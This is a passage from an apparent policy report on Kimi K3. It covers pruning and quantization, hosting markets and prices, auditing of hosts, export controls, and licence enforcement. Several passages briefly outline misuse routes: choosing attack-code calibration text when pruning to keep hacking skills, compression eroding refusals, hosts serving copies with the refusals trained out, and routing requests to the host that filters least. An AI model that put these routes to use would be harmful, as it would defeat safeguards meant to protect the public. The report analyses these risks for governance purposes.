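Quantization keeps every weight in a rougher form, whereas pruning removes some altogether. The K3 versions below use REAP, a method from *REAP the Experts* (2025), which works by running a sample of text through the model and scoring each expert. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) gives the score as

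S = average of (g × ‖E‖)

over the sample tokens that the router sent to that expert. Here g is the weight that the router gave the expert for a token, and ‖E‖ is the size of the expert's output. The person pruning the model deletes the lowest-scoring experts in each layer, and the router then picks its 16 from those that remain. The surviving experts do not change, so pruning adds no rounding error of its own.

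The experts that pruning keeps depend on the sample text used to score them. An expert that specialises in Chinese is barely active on English text, so it scores low on an English sample and the method deletes it. In *Kimi-K3-REAP-448experts*, runrunway found that adding 720,000 English tokens to an English sample changed the keep-or-delete decision for 3% of the surviving places, while adding 500,000 Chinese tokens instead changed nearly 10%. The overall share of expert activity kept, the usual summary figure, was almost identical at about 62.5%, so it did not reveal the difference. An earlier version by the same maker, pruned with almost only English text, got stuck repeating a single token when asked for a story in Chinese.

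The most thoroughly documented pruned K3 is probably hellohazime's 441 GB *Kimi-K3-REAP640-IQ1_S-GGUF*. It starts from Unsloth's 1-bit file and keeps 640 of the 896 experts in each layer, so that K3 fits on one Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory. Hellohazime used English text and code to choose which experts to keep, deliberately giving up Chinese and Japanese. Connected to Moonshot's own coding agent, the model solved five of eight paid freelance programming tasks, including two of five that a 2-bit Kimi K2.7 had failed. That is encouraging for such a heavily compressed model, but hellohazime had picked three of the eight tasks because K2.7 could already solve them, and ran no standard benchmark.

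More aggressive pruning can make the model fail. On one request from that coding agent, the 441 GB version responded correctly, while 4-bit versions with 242 to 326 experts broke down, one of them into endless repetition. For this job, keeping more experts at lower precision worked better than keeping fewer at higher precision. prometheusAIR's *Kimi-K3-REAP55-IQ1_M-GGUF* keeps 400 experts at about 2.15 bits in a 343 GB file. The company Pipe Network pruned further, keeping only 179 experts at the original 4 bits in a file of about 350 GB, according to the Taiwanese technology site 電腦王阿達.

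The smallest version, mlx-community's *Kimi-K3 MLX*, has 160 experts at 2 bits and fits in 181 GB. It can write a correct start to a function that merges overlapping intervals, a standard programming exercise. Given "The capital of France is", it repeats the phrase and never outputs "Paris". It can still write code because the remaining experts had learned it, but deleting the others removed much of its factual knowledge. Its maker calculates that a token gets about half of the router's preferred experts, and that restoring full ability would take about 376 experts and 366 GB.

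### Moving weights to slower memory

People can also keep part of a model in slower memory instead of shrinking it. Software such as llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal machines, can hold the experts in ordinary memory and the rest on an accelerator. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.5* guide says its 240 GB version of that trillion-weight model runs this way on one 24 GB graphics card, at about 10 tokens a second with 256 GB of ordinary memory. With less memory, the software has to read experts from disk, and the speed can fall below 2 tokens a second.

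Reading weights from disk works because each token uses only a few experts. Willison (2026) described hobbyists running Kimi K2.5 on a laptop with 96 GB of memory, and a 397-billion-weight Qwen model on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens a second. For K3, the most extreme example is WASTE, a program its developers announced in a discussion on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page. It stores K3's experts on disk at about 3 bits per weight, keeps only 27 GB of constantly used weights in memory, and reads roughly 17 GB from disk for each token.

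On a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory, WASTE generates about one token every three seconds. More than half of that time is spent reading from disk, and the laptop's drive is working near its limit. With an external drive, each token would take 13 seconds.

### Loadable and usable

A version is loadable if the machine can hold it in memory or stream it from disk, and produce text. It is usable if the text is good enough for a particular job and arrives soon enough. The last column of the table shows how long a 10,000-token response takes, including reasoning.

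| K3 version | Size | Experts kept | Machine | Tokens per second | Time for 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,560 GB | 896 | Eight B300s | 111 | 90 seconds |
| WASTE | 1,054 GB, on disk | 896 | 64 GB laptop | 0.33 | 8 hours |
| Unsloth, 1-bit | 594 GB | 896 | Four B200s | 36 | 5 minutes |
| AtomicChat, 1-bit | 590 GB | 896 | 64-core server, no accelerators | 1.8 | 1.5 hours |
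| hellohazime | 441 GB | 640 | One 512 GB Mac | 3.0 | 56 minutes |
| mlx-community | 181 GB | 160 | NVIDIA server | 3.9 | 42 minutes |

The generation times leave out the time to read the prompt. On the 512 GB Mac, hellohazime's version reads about 47 tokens a second, so a coding agent that starts with 24,000 tokens of instructions would take over eight minutes to produce its first word. Pipe Network's 350 GB version reportedly ran at 0.20 tokens a second, or 14 hours for the same response. Other files of similar size in the table run more than ten times as fast, so the slow speed was probably due to the machine or the software rather than the file size.

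Three tokens a second is too slow for conversation, but someone could leave a programming task running overnight. The Hugging Face post *MLX g32 bf16 conversion for TP=2 Mac Studios @20.1 tok/s average* describes a comfortable home setup, in which two linked Mac Studios run Kimi K2.7 at its original 4 bits, with no loss of quality, and produce 10,000 tokens in about eight minutes.

Compression makes the biggest difference to people who rent. At the prices used for the full model, the four B200s needed for compressed K3 cost about $38 an hour, less than half the $87 for eight B300s. But at 36 tokens a second, a single user pays about $290 per million tokens, more than the $217 for the uncompressed model.

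### What nobody has measured

Nobody appears to have published a test of how compression affects the ability of K3, or any other frontier open-weight model, to help with dangerous tasks such as developing biological weapons or attacking computer networks. The nearest formal test, *AQUA-LLM* (2025), put cybersecurity questions to small models. Models fine-tuned and then compressed to 4 bits scored almost as well as uncompressed ones, while compressed models without fine-tuning did worst. Answering questions is very different from carrying out an attack, and K3 already starts at 4 bits, so these results don't show how compressing it further would affect its dangerous capabilities.

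A less formal comparison comes closer to real misuse. *Kimi K2.6 REAP Solidity* is a pruned version of K2.6 for auditing smart contracts, the programs that move money on blockchains. Its maker ran it on a 512 GB Mac and compared its ability to trace how an attacker could exploit a flaw with the hosted model's. The model card describes the results as "workload snapshots, not a formal benchmark suite".

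Indirect evidence suggests that quantization and pruning would reduce some dangers faster than others. Models seem to lose obscure knowledge early. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that small models at 2 bits still used rare words such as "dirge" in fluent sentences after they could no longer define them. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) found that facts few other models know disappear first, though its experiments rounded the models' intermediate results rather than their weights. Performance might therefore decline more on tasks that depend on specialist facts, as much of biology does, than on hacking, which relies heavily on the coding ability that pruned versions of K3 keep best.

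Someone with a harmful purpose could also choose the sample text used for pruning. Pruning keeps the experts that the model uses most on that text, so a sample full of attack code would tend to preserve the skills needed for attacks. The same compression might weaken the model's refusals, since Jang and colleagues cite earlier work in which compression eroded safety-related behaviour.

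## What does third-party hosting change?

Someone who can't load Kimi K3 even in compressed form can still use the full model for a few dollars by sending requests to a third-party host and paying by the token. Hosting therefore removes most of the hardware barrier. It also restores some of the control that the developer gave up by publishing the weights, because users again reach the model through a company.

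### How hosting works

A customer opens an account, usually adds a payment card, and receives a key, a long password that their software attaches to every request. Hosts bill per million tokens, with separate rates for input (the text the customer sends) and output (the text the model writes). At Moonshot's rates, a job with a million tokens of input and 100,000 of output costs $4.50. Renting eight B300s to do the job alone costs about $87 an hour, plus the time to set up the software. Hosts can charge far less than a lone renter would pay because they process many customers' requests together.

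Most hosts discount input that they have recently processed. An agent resends the whole conversation at every step, so the host can reuse its record of the earlier text. K3's cached input usually costs $0.30 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal rate. Some hosts also charge less to customers who can wait. Doubleword charges $15 per million output tokens for immediate answers and $11.25 for a slower service, and it halves the input price for jobs that can take up to 24 hours.

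A customer can instead rent accelerators from a cloud company by the hour, install the software and run their own copy of the model. The cloud company knows who is paying, for which chips and for how long, but ordinarily sees no prompts or answers. This privacy would protect someone planning an intrusion, but many people want it for good reasons. A July 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a company that investigated an intrusion with an open-weight model on its own machines, so that none of its sensitive data had to leave.

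| Way of using K3 | Who sees the prompts | Who can filter requests | Who can cut the user off | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | Moonshot | Moonshot | Moonshot | $15 per million output tokens |
| Third-party host | The host | The host | The host, but others remain | $9 to $22.50 per million output tokens |
| Rented accelerators | Only the user | Only the user | The landlord | $38 to $152 an hour |
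| Owned accelerators | Only the user | Only the user | Nobody | About $740,000 to buy |

### K3's hosts and their prices

On 27 July, when Moonshot published the weights, seven hosts were already selling K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many hosts through one account. Willison noted that most of them charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output. By 30 November, OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* page for K3 listed 19 hosts, not counting those that sell only directly. K3's licence requires larger hosting companies to reach an agreement with Moonshot first, which may have kept some away but didn't prevent a market from forming.

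The 19 hosts had 28 listings in total, some for faster versions at a higher price. The table shows five, with the cost of the job described above.

| Listing on 30 November | Input, per million | Output, per million | Tokens per second | Cost of the job | Time to write 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | $3.00 | $15.00 | 229 | $4.50 | 44 seconds |
| Lowest output price | $0.25 | $9.00 | 36 | $1.15 | 4.6 minutes |
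| Lowest input price | $0.15 | $12.29 | 93 | $1.37 | 1.8 minutes |
| Slowest | $1.85 | $9.50 | 22 | $2.80 | 7.6 minutes |
| Highest price (faster of two "fast" listings) | $4.50 | $22.50 | 110 | $6.75 | 1.5 minutes |

Nine listings still charged exactly Moonshot's prices. Ten charged less than $0.50 per million input tokens, but most of those hosts charged as much, or nearly as much, for cached input as for new input. An agent resends mostly old text, so the actual discount from Moonshot's prices is much smaller. At one host with Moonshot's prices, almost 96% of the input was cached, and customers paid an average of $0.42 per million input tokens.

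Older models with looser terms cost much less. Kimi K2 uses the permissive MIT licence with one added condition, that very large companies display the model's name. OpenRouter lists K2 at $0.57 for input and $2.30 for output, and TokenCalc's *Moonshotai/Kimi K2.5* lists a later version at $0.60 and $3.00. K3's standard output price is five to six and a half times as high. K3 uses a little over three times as many active weights per token, which explains part of the difference. The rest might reflect K3's quality, the larger machines it needs or the cost of an agreement with Moonshot, but it isn't possible to tell from prices alone how much each contributes.

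Even K3's price excludes few people. At Moonshot's rate, $20 buys 1.3 million output tokens, or about a million words. *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out* (2026), a blog post by LLM Gateway, another company that routes requests between hosts, advertises that users can start for free without a credit card.

### Do all hosts serve the same model?

Two hosts can offer different services under the same model name. According to the measurement study *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a host may quantize or fine-tune the model, add a watermark or a safety layer, rewrite prompts, change the default settings, or pass requests to a related model. The French government's site for comparing models has run into this problem. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the site, warns that some hosts, notably through OpenRouter, may serve versions at 8 bits or lower without saying so. A host has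 less to gain from quantizing K3, because Moonshot's own file is already at 4 bits and compressing it further would noticeably reduce quality.

Speed is easier to compare across hosts than quality. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports a September speed test of the 70-billion-weight version of Apertus, a Swiss open-weight model, at five hosts and on the developers' own servers. Replies of equal length took between 1.9 and 4.3 seconds, and the wait for the first token varied almost sixfold. The developers could not settle how quality compared, because most of their benchmarks need the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers, which several hosts don't provide, and limits on the number of requests slowed the other tests.

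Where probabilities are available, a tester can compare a host with a trusted copy. *Token Arena* (2026) scores this as

F = 100 × (1 − D ÷ Z)

where D measures how far the host's next-token probabilities differ from those of the developer's own service over 1,024 fixed prompts, and Z is a constant that sets the scale. Identical services have a D of zero and score 100. A score of at least 99.5 counts as faithful, one between 95 and 99.5 as drifted, and anything lower as quantized or modified. So a host whose D is 2% of Z scores 98 and counts as drifted. The benchmark doesn't penalise hosts that disclose quantization in the product's name.

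*DiFR* (2025) tried a related method on five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, sending each the same 2,000 prompts. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more from the 16-bit reference than the other two. Their services weren't necessarily worse, because harmless differences, such as in how the conversation is formatted, also raise the divergence score.

*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that needs only the text a service returns. The tester sends the same narrowly worded question many times and compares the counts of each answer with those expected from the original model. A separate test collects 20 long outputs and looks at the worst of them. These worst cases varied across the seven services tested. An average would hide them, though one bad run can ruin a long agent task.

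Tests that use outputs to check whether a host is running the original model are not hard to fool. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites a study in which such tests were unreliable when the host had quantized the model or replaced only part of it. It also mentions the Kimi Vendor Verifier, Moonshot's tool for checking other companies' deployments.

Hosts also differ in tool support and reliability. Of K3's 19 hosts, 17 let the model call tools, which agents need. On 25 November OpenRouter showed one listing as working 77% of the time, and five days later it showed a listing at the same prices as working 100% of the time. A misuser with a long task would therefore need some trial and error to choose a host, which is only a nuisance.

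### What hosts can control, and what they do

A third-party host has the same control over its customers as Moonshot has over its own. It can check who opens an account, log requests, filter prompts and answers, ban users and stop offering the model, but it can't control use of the model on other servers.

The published terms suggest that hosts keep the right to act but promise little active policing. Databricks, a data and AI company, lists two restrictions on use in its terms for the Kimi models it hosts. Customers may not use the models to build competing ones, and they may not remove ownership notices. Databricks can suspend a customer at once if it reasonably suspects a breach. Nothing on the page concerns weapons or hacking, though Databricks' general customer agreement also applies and may cover them. NVIDIA (2026), which has run a trial K3 service since 20 August, makes users responsible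 for inputs and outputs and expects them to add their own guardrails before deployment. Two companies are a small sample, and the audits described above don't fill the gap. They measure whether a host serves the right model, so a host could pass all of them while accepting any customer and any request.

Checking customers' identities is difficult. A payment card may reveal little about where someone is from or whom they work for. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for every customer, as *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts. Knowing who the customer is isn't always enough either.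 *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed supplying the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, a gap in US export controls.

Marketplaces weaken the controls further. A host that receives a request through a marketplace may see only the marketplace's account, not the person who sent the request. When a host returns an error, OpenRouter sends the request to another one. Customers can also choose or exclude hosts, so anyone who finds out which host filters least can send all their requests there. These features exist for reliability and price, and most customers use them for that, but they also make it easy for customers to keep using K3 when one host drops it.

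### If one host does nothing

Even if 18 hosts screen carefully, a misuser can use a nineteenth that doesn't if they find one, and that host could be anywhere in the world. It could also offer a copy of K3 with the refusals trained out, which anyone with an account could use without the hardware to load it.

Cost limits this somewhat, because K3 is cheap to serve only to large numbers of customers at once. At the speed Lambda measured with 32 simultaneous requests, a lax host with a few dozen steady customers would have to charge around $140 per million output tokens to cover its chip rental, more than nine times Moonshot's price. That might deter a casual user, but it would be a minor expense for a criminal group that expects to steal millions. A host could lower its price by also attracting ordinary customers, but it would then have a legitimate business to lose.

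The host also needs accelerators, and if it rents them from a cloud company, that company can cut it off. This makes the cloud company a second point of control, even though it never sees a prompt. That control helps only if the company is subject to a government willing to make it act.

### Proposals to regulate hosts and landlords

Khawam argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still reduce the risks if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Companies that sell access to models or computing are natural candidates, since most people who want to use a model like K3 have to go through one. Some opponents of export controls also favour acting through these companies. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should abandon controls that fail, but that the firms providing access to models are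 often best placed to deal with misuse.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer rules that would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training very large models. The reporting rules never took effect, and a new administration later revoked the executive order behind them. Concern has since moved to Chinese companies that use restricted chips remotely. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China uses the cloud to get around chip controls. A bill before Congress would clarify that export control law covers some foreign remote access to computers in the United States. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the bill is likely to bring heavier know-your-customer duties.

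The Commerce Department did not wait for the bill and issued an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, sellers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that already provide such computing have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also repeals the previous administration's export control on model weights.

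"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them, whereas Hyperstack ran K3 on 32. The rule could hamper a Chinese company that wants to train models abroad or serve them at scale, but a small group could run its own copy on far fewer rented chips. The rule also applies only if the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of those places, so it doesn't cover a criminal group based elsewhere.

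The US government could also put pressure on the developers. In late summer, people began to worry that it would add Chinese open-weight companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it, over allegations that they had trained their models on the outputs of American ones. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had listed none of them for this by mid-October, and describes a policy of technical defences and procurement bans instead of a blanket ban. Forcing American hosts to drop Chinese models would go further and could backfire, because customers could move to Chinese and offshore hosts, which US police would find harder to question. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that China gives the weights away and sells the products around them, and a ban on American hosting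 could send those sellers more customers.

Just Security, a law and policy publication, argues that export controls on open models would force developers to identify everyone who obtains them, which would destroy open access, and would do little about misuse at home. The first objection is much weaker if hosts and landlords have to identify customers instead, since anyone could still download the weights. The second still applies to any rule that covers only foreign customers. The Institute for Security and Technology says that limits on remote access give up some commercial competitiveness and innovation for security.

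Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly that people will get around any single point of control. It recommends several layers, including limits on access to inference. For K3, identity checks by GPU rental companies would be the layer that reaches people who run their own copies, but even these checks would reveal little, because eight B300s for a weekend is an ordinary order.

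## What does a licence restrict, and who obeys it?

Kimi K3's licence requires a large hosting company to get Moonshot AI's agreement before selling access to the model. It doesn't require this of someone who rents eight accelerators for a weekend, or of a bank that runs K3 for its own staff. Its conditions are almost entirely about money, and it has no list of forbidden uses.

### Kinds of licence

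A licence is the copyright holder's permission to copy, run and alter a model, along with any conditions the holder attaches. Open-weight releases commonly use five kinds of terms.

| Kind | Example | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Z.ai's GLM-4.5 (MIT) | Keep the copyright notice |
| Acceptable use policy | Meta's Llama 2 | Avoid listed purposes, including weapons, military work and espionage |
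| Threshold clause | Kimi K2 | Display the model's name in very large products |
| Non-commercial | Cohere's Command R | Make no commercial use of the model |
| Gated download | Llama models on Hugging Face | Give personal details and accept the terms before downloading |

Developers often combine these measures. Recent Llama models come with the form and the list of banned purposes, plus a clause requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence.

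Unlike the other terms, a gate takes effect before the user has the files. It also gives the developer a record that a named person accepted the terms. But it controls access to only one copy, and anyone who downloads that copy can repost the weights without a gate.

### The Kimi K3 licence

The text that Moonshot AI published with K3 begins much like the MIT licence. Anyone may use, change, share and sell the model if they keep the notices and obey the law. Two further conditions apply to large companies:

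- A company that operates a "Model as a Service" business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose, if it and its affiliates together have revenue above $20 million in any 12 consecutive months.
- A commercial product or service with more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display "Kimi K3" on its user interface.

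Both conditions exempt internal use, meaning use that gives outsiders no access to the model, its outputs or its capabilities. They also exempt anyone who uses K3 through Moonshot's own products or its certified inference partners.

"Model as a Service" means selling or giving others access to inference or fine-tuning that lets them meaningfully control the inputs, parameters or training data. An app that builds the model into particular features doesn't count, and neither does a marketplace that only relays requests to other companies' servers.

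The display rule depends on one product's monthly revenue, while the agreement rule depends on the whole group's annual revenue. An average of $1.7 million a month across the group is enough to trigger the agreement rule, even if none of it comes from K3. The blog Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

| User of K3 | Needs an agreement? | Must display the name? |
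|---|---|---|
| Bank running its own copy for staff | No | No |
| Host whose group earns $15 million a year | No | No |
| Host whose group earns $25 million a year | Yes | No |
| Coding app earning $30 million a month, on its own copy | No | Yes |
| The same app, using a certified partner | No | No |

A criminal group with its own copy of the weights would also need no agreement. The only licence term it would break is the requirement to obey the law, and it is already breaking the law.

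The agreement rule is new with K3, as Willison (2026) notes. Under K2's licence, hosts of any size could sell access without asking.

### Who can sue, and how they would find out

Only the party that granted the licence can enforce it, which for K3 means Moonshot. If someone uses K3 to break into a company's systems, neither the company nor a government has a claim under the licence, though both may have remedies under other laws.

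Moonshot could sue a licensee who ignores a condition of K3's licence for copyright infringement, because the licensee would be copying without permission. A US appeals court accepted this reasoning for open-source software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* in 2008, and K3's licence similarly grants permission "subject to the following conditions". However, US copyright protects human authorship, while weights come out of an automated training process. No court appears to have settled whether weights qualify for copyright protection.

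A claim for breach of contract would avoid that problem, but a contract binds only people who accepted it. People who filled in a form to download the weights plainly did, but those who got the files from a torrent, or from a stranger's compressed copy, may never have seen the terms.

K3's licence also gives Moonshot few tools for finding breaches. It doesn't let Moonshot audit users, require them to report revenue or specify a court for disputes. Moonshot can easily spot an unlicensed host, since hosts have to advertise. A product that uses K3 without disclosing it is harder to identify, although outsiders can compare its outputs with K3's, and Moonshot cannot detect private use. Violators with more paying customers are therefore more likely to be caught, and Moonshot could sue them for more.

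### Three cases

Meta announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, in February 2023 and gave the weights only to approved researchers, for non-commercial use. About a week later someone posted them as a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta sent takedown notices, including one to GitHub over a script that downloaded the files, but the torrent kept circulating. Within days the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which could run the smallest version on a laptop. That version had 7 billion weights, which take up 3.5 GB at 4 bits each, so hardware did little to slow the spread either. The leak is weaker evidence about whether companies obey licences, because Meta would have noticed a company that built a product on the leaked weights and had reason to sue it.

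The second case concerns the ban on military use. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military, some of them at its Academy of Military Science, had built a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT on a Llama model. Meta called the use unauthorised but could do little else. The breach came to light because the researchers had described it in a published paper, and a less open group would probably have gone unnoticed. Hardware was no obstacle either, since ChatBIT's base model had 13 billion weights, which take up 6.5 GB at 4 bits each and fit on an ordinary gaming card.

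In March 2026 Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the coding tool Cursor, launched a coding model called Composer 2. Reports soon followed that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, and Anysphere acknowledged this, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. The licence required products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display Kimi K2.5's name. Anysphere had announced annual revenue above $1 billion the previous November, which is more than $80 million a month, so the case raised the question of whether a large business would follow a display rule.

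Moonshot didn't complain but congratulated the Cursor team in a statement that Willison reproduces. The statement explained that Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks, a hosting company, under an "authorized commercial partnership". Nobody outside the companies knows what that partnership required, so we can't tell from this case whether Anysphere broke the display rule. But the case shows that a developer may prefer having a prominent customer to suing it. K3's exemption for certified partners would explicitly cover a similar arrangement.

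### How terms get lost in copying

People who publish a modified model usually choose its licence themselves, often from a menu on Hugging Face. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt and colleagues, 2025) traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases where an application used a model, the application's makers had replaced restrictive licence terms with permissive ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructed family trees for nearly two million Hugging Face models and also found that licences drift towards permissive terms, often in violation of the original model's licence.

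Both studies measured which licence people declared, not how they used the model. A student who puts an MIT label on a modified Llama has broken a rule about labels but may never use the model in a banned way. The practical harm falls on the next user, who sees the MIT label and has no reason to check for other terms. Relabelling doesn't cancel the original terms, so a company that relies on the wrong label could still face a claim from the developer.

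K3's terms cover derivative works and require every copy to include the notices. Moonshot loses almost no revenue when a hobbyist omits them from a pruned version, because anyone large enough to owe it money will have lawyers who check where the model came from.

### Hosts and large companies do comply

The behaviour of the largest cloud companies is the clearest sign that K3's licence has an effect. K2's licence required no agreement, and Amazon added Kimi K2 Thinking to Bedrock, its model-hosting service, in December 2025. A month after Moonshot published K3's weights, Amazon, Microsoft and Google were still negotiating over whether they could host it. K3's size and the political row around it may also have slowed them, but they were negotiating over exactly what the new clause demands.

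Reuters first reported the talks in late August. Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on the three companies' clouds, in line with the terms it had outlined to other large customers, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). Outlook Business, also summarising Reuters, says the companies had yet to settle how to split the revenue, who gets access to what data, and how to audit the number of tokens sold. An audit would provide oversight that the public licence lacks. The talks were at an early stage and might not lead to a deal.

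Smaller companies had already signed deals with Moonshot. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT firm, announced in July that it would share revenue from Kimi tokens. Together AI, an American host, announced a strategic partnership with Moonshot that covers K3 and its future open-weight models. *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, points out that several independent hosts sell K3 at nearly the same price, which is odd for a model that anyone can download because the hosts' costs differ. The article found no evidence that Moonshot sets the price.

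K3 usually sells for $15 per million output tokens, so a 30% share would be $4.50, almost twice Kimi K2's full price of $2.30. The smaller hosts haven't disclosed whether they pay a similar rate, but if they do, it would account for about a third of the gap between the two models' prices. The licence would then be raising the price of hosted access for everyone, including users it doesn't bind, though K3 would still be cheap.

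A host's terms can also be stricter than the developer's. Databricks bans building competing models, whereas K3's public licence has no such ban and expressly permits derivative models. A Databricks customer therefore has fewer rights, at least on paper, than someone who downloads the weights.

### The US debate over Chinese models

Moonshot was seeking contracts with American companies while American officials were considering how to keep its models out. In April a House committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of foreign companies that copy US models and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The alleged copying is distillation, or training one model on another's outputs.

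K3's launch in July greatly intensified the argument. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 model and obtaining restricted chips. Moonshot denied distilling other companies' models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who thought Fable 5 had appeared too late to make much difference. On 22 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations over covert, industrial-scale distillation (Trivium China's *US and China to clash over Chinese open models* (2026)).

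Officials and commentators also suggested declaring a national emergency to restrict transactions, banning government use of Chinese models, having regulators send warning letters, and making companies that host the models legally liable. One source in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) said to expect something slower than a ban, built on procurement rules, Entity List threats and public pressure on American users. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, warned that the leading closed laboratories were already a duopoly by revenue.

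The industry responded with a letter signed initially by 179 companies and later by OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The copy published by Microsoft (2026) warns that relying on a few providers creates "single points of failure". Microsoft, Google and Amazon also stood to earn money from hosting K3, as the August talks showed. Anthropic, which didn't sign, opposes a blanket ban on open weights but wants policies to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. Those policies would also protect its own business.

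Supporters of restrictions point to misuse as well as copying. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites US government tests in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The article still predicts that a rushed ban would fail because people already have the weights, and it proposes published tests first, then restrictions based on the results. The Atlantic Council objects that American startups and scientists regularly use these models, and would rather regulate what people do with them.

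The US government has targeted what the developers need instead of listing the developers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes a November clampdown on the tactics Chinese laboratories rely on, which included a new Commerce Department rule on remote access to chips.

### Why a contract gives governments a hold

A host can download a model and sell the tokens it generates without dealing with the developer, who may never know. US sanctions and trade laws mostly regulate dealings with foreign parties, so it is unclear what the government could forbid.

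Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official who specialises in these laws, doubts that courts would let the government prohibit this kind of use. According to Interconnected's account of the argument, a download might count as a transfer of "information" rather than a service or other transaction. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law behind most US sanctions, exempts such transfers. In 2020, two federal courts relied on this exemption when they blocked the Commerce Department's restrictions on TikTok. The Constitution may be a further obstacle. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but proposes building First Amendment protections into any system for licensing them regardless.

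K3's licence requires large hosts to sign a contract with Moonshot, a Chinese company, and probably to pay it. If the US government sanctioned Moonshot, a host that carried out the contract would clearly be doing business with a sanctioned party. The Commerce Department could also use its programme for information and communications technology and services (ICTS), which lets it block transactions with companies controlled by "foreign adversaries" when it finds a security risk. A host that had signed a contract would struggle to argue that no transaction had taken place.

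The ICTS programme has two precedents. In June 2024 Commerce banned the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law could compel it to cooperate with the intelligence services and its software had privileged access to users' computers. In January 2025 Commerce banned a whole category of products, connected-vehicle technology from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. The Kaspersky reasoning fits a downloaded model badly, since K3 on an American server sends nothing back to Beijing. It would fit better if a host gave Moonshot usage data, which is one of the points the cloud companies have been negotiating.

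The hold doesn't extend to hosts below the threshold, companies running K3 internally, hosts outside American jurisdiction or anyone who ignores the licence. An American host could also keep serving K3 without an agreement, expecting that a sanctioned Chinese company would have trouble suing it. Few large companies would take that risk, so sanctions would probably remove K3 from the biggest American clouds and leave it available almost everywhere else. China may gain similar control. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on its own AI technology, including open weights. Moonshot would have to comply with those restrictions whatever its contracts promised.

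### How licence terms affect the EU exemption

In the European Union, licence terms also affect the developer's own duties. The EU AI Act exempts developers of some open-source general-purpose models from writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, a developer has to publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, under a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out several common restrictions. A model loses the exemption if its licence limits it to research or non-commercial use, restricts use above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular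 uses. The licence may still require credit to the developer and set narrow, proportionate limits on uses that seriously threaten public safety.

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences clearly meet the guidelines, but K3's clearly doesn't because it requires large hosts to get a separate agreement. Kimi K2's licence is harder to classify. Its only extra condition is a form of credit, which the guidelines allow, but the condition applies only to licensees above a certain size.

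For the largest models the licence makes no difference, because the exemption excludes models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

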